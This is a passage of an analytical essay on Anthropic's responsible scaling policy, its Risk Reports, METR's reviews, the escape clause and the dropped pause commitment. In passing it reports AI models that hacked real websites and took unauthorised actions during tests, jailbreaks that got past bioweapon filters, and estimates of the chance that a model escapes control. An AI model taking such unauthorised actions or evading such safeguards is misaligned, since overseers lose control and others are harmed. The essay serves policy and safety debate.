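The remaining disagreement is about what should happen when nobody can produce a good estimate. Under Campos's approach, the developer has then failed to show that the project is safe, whereas the combined approach allows the project to continue below the capability threshold, even though the calculation behind that threshold is uncertain.

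Koessler and colleagues noted that the text companies signed at the 2024 Seoul summit let them define intolerable risk through model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model. A company could therefore comply without stating a probability.

Campos's organisation, SaferAI, developed his argument into *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). Its four components are identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Assessors also began to judge the companies' policies in similar terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the policies against detailed criteria and treats explaining how the company keeps risk acceptable as one purpose of a policy. It also predicts that the policies will have shortcomings because AI risk-management standards are so new.

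The standards still left many problems unsolved in 2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists some for each of the usual steps of risk management, using definitions from ISO. Developers could have adopted those steps in 2023, as Campos wanted, but no other industry had finished methods for AI that they could copy.

### Capability tests became harder to interpret

Relying on capability thresholds assumes that developers can tell when a model has crossed one. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that this was much harder than it had expected, and that its models were in what it called a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, because knowing biology is only part of building a weapon.

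It supported an extensive trial in a physical laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish.

Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards without proof that the threshold had been crossed. This counts in the policy's favour, since uncertainty led to more protection. But the uncertainty also weakened the case the company could make to other developers and to governments, and making that case was one of the reasons for having clear thresholds.

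The result supports Campos's complaint that the thresholds were underspecified, but it also points to a difficulty with his proposal. A risk estimate needs the same information about what the model can do, plus estimates of how many people would misuse it and how well the safeguards would work. If a long laboratory trial cannot settle what the model can do, a precise probability of catastrophe is even harder to estimate.

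Safeguards can also fail in ways that a capability test would never reveal. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were supposed to block dangerous answers from May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. A full risk estimate would need to include the chance of such a gap.

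### Risk Reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic moved closer to the process Campos had described when it began publishing Risk Reports in 2026. It committed to publishing one every three to six months. Each report explains how the models' capabilities, the possible routes to harm and the safeguards relate to one another, and then gives an overall level of risk. The first *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered threats including sabotage by Anthropic's models. The second appeared on 14 August and described the situation up to 15 July.

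The August report divides the risk from misalignment into three sources: misalignment the company knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. The expected harm from each source is the probability that the misalignment occurs, times the harm it would cause, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The total risk is the sum of the three. This method is risk assessment as Campos describes it in his third step.

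The main claims are still stated in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* calls severe and widespread unknown misalignment "very unlikely" and says catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose that such misalignment would cause a catastrophe unless something stopped it, and that "somewhat likely" means 60%. The chance of catastrophe from this source is then 0.4% if "very unlikely" means 1 in 100, and 0.004% if it means 1 in 10,000. Campos's 2023 objection to the word "unlikely" also applies to these claims.

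Anthropic raised its overall rating for this kind of risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the higher rating was right because the underlying arguments were so uncertain. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he accepts the formula as true by definition but does not know how anyone would calculate the sum. He also rejects the claim that the company's list of threats is sufficient. The misalignment section covers eight ways a model could deliberately cause harm and excludes honest mistakes, although much of the damage in that summer's security failures at OpenAI was incidental to what the models were trying to do.

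His most concrete example comes from Anthropic's own tests. Models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old records after the events at OpenAI. Safeguards that depend on staff noticing bad behaviour should therefore count for less in the calculation.

METR, which promoted RSPs in 2023 when it was called ARC Evals, reviewed several of these assessments. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, though not negligible, but found some of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development.

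In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that misalignment risk had indeed been low in July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

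METR's review of Anthropic's internal report was fairly light, without wider access to the company's records. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. Their judgement gives some support to a policy built around capabilities, since limited capabilities were the main reason for believing the risk was low. That reason weakens as models improve, so their judgement gives little assurance about the next model. The report would fail Campos's standard, because METR accepted its conclusion without accepting that Anthropic had demonstrated it.

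By November, METR also considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research, though its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, had described the wider problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She wrote that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and she found it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months.

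Cotra wanted the evidence to be public so that others could develop standards from it. METR had much greater access to Anthropic for its November work, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about the risk, but the people exposed to that risk cannot check most of the evidence behind those conclusions.

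## Whether the policies give false reassurance and a licence to race

In 2023 critics expected RSPs to mislead people who cannot check a company's evidence about risk and have to rely on what the company and its supporters tell them. They objected that the name treats continued scaling as responsible before anyone has tested the next model. They accused supporters of making AI development sound safer than they believed it was. They also warned that a company could always justify breaking its own limits by pointing to a more careless competitor.

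### The name

Siméon Campos, writing as simeon_c, argued that the phrase "responsible scaling" leaves out the option of not scaling. A safety test should be able to end in a decision to stop, but a company that uses this name has announced before the test that it will scale. He thought "catastrophic scaling" would be more accurate if ASL-3 systems were as risky as the experts he had asked believed. He proposed the name "Voluntary Safety Commitments", which would not suggest that the promises were sufficient or that governments should copy them.

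Campos found the same overconfidence in the policies' content. Anthropic had already specified safeguards for ASL-3 models while it was still working out how large the biological risk was. He asked whether any result of that work could make the company stop for two years and discard its plans. ARC Evals had published a graph with a "safe region" without arguing that risk would develop as the graph showed. Campos expected the risk to reach a level that nobody could manage in the foreseeable future.

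Paul Christiano conceded in October 2023 that the name "responsible scaling policy" might be wrong, but he wanted companies to have to defend a public claim that they were acting responsibly. Campos's essay is an example of how this can work, since he asked what level of risk would deserve the word "responsible".

The name "responsible scaling policy" did not spread far, though Anthropic still uses it. The companies at the Seoul summit promised "safety frameworks", and the state laws that followed also require frameworks. Campos's alternative name would have dropped "scaling" but included "commitments", which caused more trouble in 2026.

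### The charge of safety-washing

Safety-washing means using the language or appearance of safety work to present an activity as safer than it is. In an October 2023 post, Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signed only as Gabe accused much of the AI safety community of helping companies do this. They had talked with researchers, investors and politicians about halting progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They wrote that too many people privately thought a halt would be best but publicly argued for something milder because they considered a halt infeasible.

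Leahy and Gabe argued that anyone who hides a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, whatever the intention. They called RSPs the "newest example" of this, because many supporters were much more vocal about the policies than about wanting AGI progress to stop. As a result, people told Leahy and Gabe that most of the safety community disagreed with them and that there was an acceptable way to continue scaling. The two men criticised Christiano by name for his silence.

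A commenter on the post replied that supporting a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, provided they don't hide their preference for $20. Another asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy and the AI companies really believed that progress should stop. If they did not, Leahy and Gabe were mistaking an honest disagreement for concealment.

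The accusation of concealment is weak against the leading supporters, since Karnofsky, Christiano and ARC Evals had all published their reservations by the end of that month. But a politician who hears that a company has a responsible scaling policy will probably not read those reservations. Karnofsky answered that it is wrong to fight an improvement because people might mistake it for a full solution. That is a good answer if the improvement lasts, but if a company later withdraws the promise that reassured people, they may have given up stronger measures for nothing.

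### The escape clause

An RSP without exceptions could do harm if only careful developers adopted it, because they would stop at their limits while careless ones continued. ARC Evals therefore suggested an escape clause, which Karnofsky (2026) quotes in full in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic put a narrower clause in its first policy and broadened it a year later, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

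| Version | When the developer may loosen its limits | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals, September 2023 | It believes that other developers' scaling poses an unacceptable risk, and it has exhausted other ways to prevent this, including intensive advocacy for regulation | Tell its staff, its board and state authorities that its scaling is no longer safe, and keep working for limits on everyone, itself included |
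| Anthropic, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent, where AI would help to stop it | Consult governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, so that Anthropic would add little risk | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government |

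Anthropic's 2023 clause allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in something close to self-defence. The 2024 clause required only that a competitor had reached a capability threshold with weaker safeguards and posed a serious risk.

Campos called ARC Evals' proposal a "white knight clause" and thought it destroyed the commitments around it. He wrote that some companies are safer than others, but none considers itself the bad one. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would argue that they needed to be at the frontier to solve alignment, while Meta and Mistral would argue that they were preventing a few companies from concentrating power. He also doubted that having to inform the authorities would restrain anyone, because a company has little to fear from reporting to a government so inattentive that the company feels it must step in. Campos was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened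 version, but he did not think a company should decide whether to increase a catastrophic risk to everyone else.

Supporters of the clause argue that if one company pauses alone, it gives the lead to whoever cares least about safety. Karnofsky wrote that some companies not far behind the frontier would see such a pause as an opportunity, and that it would probably help them recruit and raise money. He also thought the leader in a race is in the best position to propose that everyone stop, since others will not suspect it of asking only because it is losing.

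How much a developer achieves by pausing alone depends on the type of danger. Suppose five developers have equally capable models with inadequate safeguards. A terrorist needs only one of the models, so the risk hardly changes if one developer withdraws its own. Each developer can truthfully claim to add almost nothing, although together the five create the whole risk. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, every model adds to the risk. If each has an independent 2% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 9.6% with five models (1 − 0.98⁵) and 7.8% with four (1 − 0.98⁴). The argument that "others will do it anyway" is therefore much weaker for loss of control than for misuse, but the 2024 clause did not distinguish between them.

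### The ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers and block help with weapons. The company also limited how much data could leave its systems, to make the model weights harder to steal.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards) as they are without something very much like the RSP. Many departments had to cooperate, with engineers building the classifiers into the product and others deciding which customers could have exemptions, and cloud partners had to run the same filters. A published goal gave them all a reason to do it. He is less sure the result justified so much effort.

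Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that a determined person could still jailbreak basically any model in about ten hours. His example involved a chemical weapon, which the safeguards did not cover at the time. The team behind the example said in the same discussion that it later got past the biological filters too, after about 40 hours of work, and that Anthropic then fixed the flaw. So the filters made misuse harder, but a skilled group could still get through.

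The security half of ASL-3 is less impressive. The only insiders the standard originally exempted were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders and to any insider working for a state. Karnofsky considered the tougher goal unrealistic in the time available, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement in the same month it had to meet it.

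Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that followed Anthropic in adopting such frameworks, and Anthropic reports that some also introduced filters for biological weapons similar to its own. This is evidence against the view that the policies only provided cover for a race, because they led companies to pay for some safeguards, though at a level that Anthropic could reach without pausing development.

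### The removal of the pause commitment

Anthropic would have found the next level much harder. Its old policy implied that models able to accelerate AI research dramatically would need protection against theft by states. Company leaders thought such models might well arrive within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

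On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contains the commitment to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards among its own plans but moved security against state-level attackers to the industry-wide recommendations. It wrote that it could not commit to these on its own.

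Version 3.0 still provides for a delay in two situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. If several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the most likely situation, Anthropic may continue.

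Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the new policy goes far beyond the 2024 escape clause. That clause applied only if another developer had passed a threshold or was about to, and only if Anthropic's added risk was small. Now Anthropic can be the first to cross a threshold, and the added risk need not be small. If the case for continuing relies heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it, and the company has to explain it in a Risk Report.

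Anthropic replaced the old commitments with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company describes the goals as ambitious but achievable, not as hard commitments. By April it had met two, although one was only to launch security research projects. A more demanding goal was to find jailbreaks at least as well as the combined participants in its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

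Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0, wrote that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of RSPs. He had wanted them to push companies to build safeguards, to test practices that regulators could later require, and to create agreement about the risks. None of this required an unbreakable promise. He regretted that the first policy had given such a strong impression of one, and held Anthropic responsible for that.

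He also argued that the old commitments distorted the company's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require a pause or slowdown that he thought would badly damage the company and do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he did not think this had led the company to make unreasonable decisions. A commenter under Leahy and Gabe's post had predicted this pressure in 2023, writing that a company with billions of dollars from Amazon had a strong incentive to decide that it had not reached ASL-3 yet.

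Karnofsky's argument is a serious objection to any system in which a company both judges whether it has crossed a threshold and faces the consequences if it has. One solution is to remove those consequences. Another is to have someone else make the judgement, which critics had wanted from the start.

### The charge of broken promises

Habryka agreed that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he objected to what the company's staff had told people. He wrote that employees had assured him more than a dozen times that the RSP would prevent Anthropic from talking itself out of pausing later. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose position he considered consistent. Karnofsky's 2024 paper had suggested that a company might stop following its commitments if a developer without such commitments was close to building a more capable model.

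A critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would actually pause. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the sentence in which Anthropic committed to pausing, and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". In 2026 he said that he had only described what the policy contained and had not claimed that it would never change. That is an accurate account of what he had said, but the critic had asked about the company's behaviour, which also depended on whether its leaders would rewrite the conditions.

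Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the old rules. He still thought it had broken promises people had relied on, and that this would make future agreements between companies and governments harder. He wanted Anthropic to write that it "intends" to do things instead of calling them commitments.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted part of the charge. He wrote that much of the first RSP's text, and many statements by employees including himself, made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. He agreed that the RSP played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety, and he expected that staff had sometimes used it to dismiss critics. He did not accept that the RSP had made regulation less likely.

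Habryka also gave an example of false reassurance affecting people's plans. He had often argued with people in AI safety who thought the US needed to build powerful AI before China. When he objected that China would steal the models, they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this. Another participant in the discussion had talked about AI security with funders and policy groups and had never heard anyone mention the RSP in those conversations. These are personal recollections, so they do not show how common the mistake was.

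Williams and Freund reacted negatively to version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They added that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

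A few months later, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, provided that the leading companies took part and could prove they had slowed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think the proposal was genuine.

### What Anthropic did without the commitment

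Later versions in 2026 did not restore the pause commitment. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The August Risk Report lists the changes since February, which mainly concern capability thresholds and Risk Reports.

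In mid-August Anthropic maintained that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in that report. OpenAI had just introduced new precautions for its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the start of September Anthropic had paused some training after its models took unauthorised actions during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies were slowing some of their work but that "neither is stopping".

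On 10 November, less than nine months after version 3.0, Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this judgement on the models it expected to build, not those it had observed. The announcement fits both Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would find it easier to be candid once an admission no longer forced it to pause, and the critics' view that companies withdraw burdensome promises shortly before they would have to keep them. The old policy might not have required a pause yet, since its thresholds applied to what a model could already do.

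Anthropic then slowed down anyway. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

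This counts against the prediction that a company will always use its competitors as a reason to continue. It also weakens the claim that slowing down alone would do a company too much harm, although six weeks is far shorter than the pause of several years that Karnofsky had in mind. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a significant sacrifice to pause for an extended period. In early December it was too soon to tell whether the delay met those conditions.

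When he announced the delay, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In 2023 the company had tried to specify in advance what evidence would make it stop. Its leaders now decide whether to stop, unless Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its close competitors are demonstrably careful.
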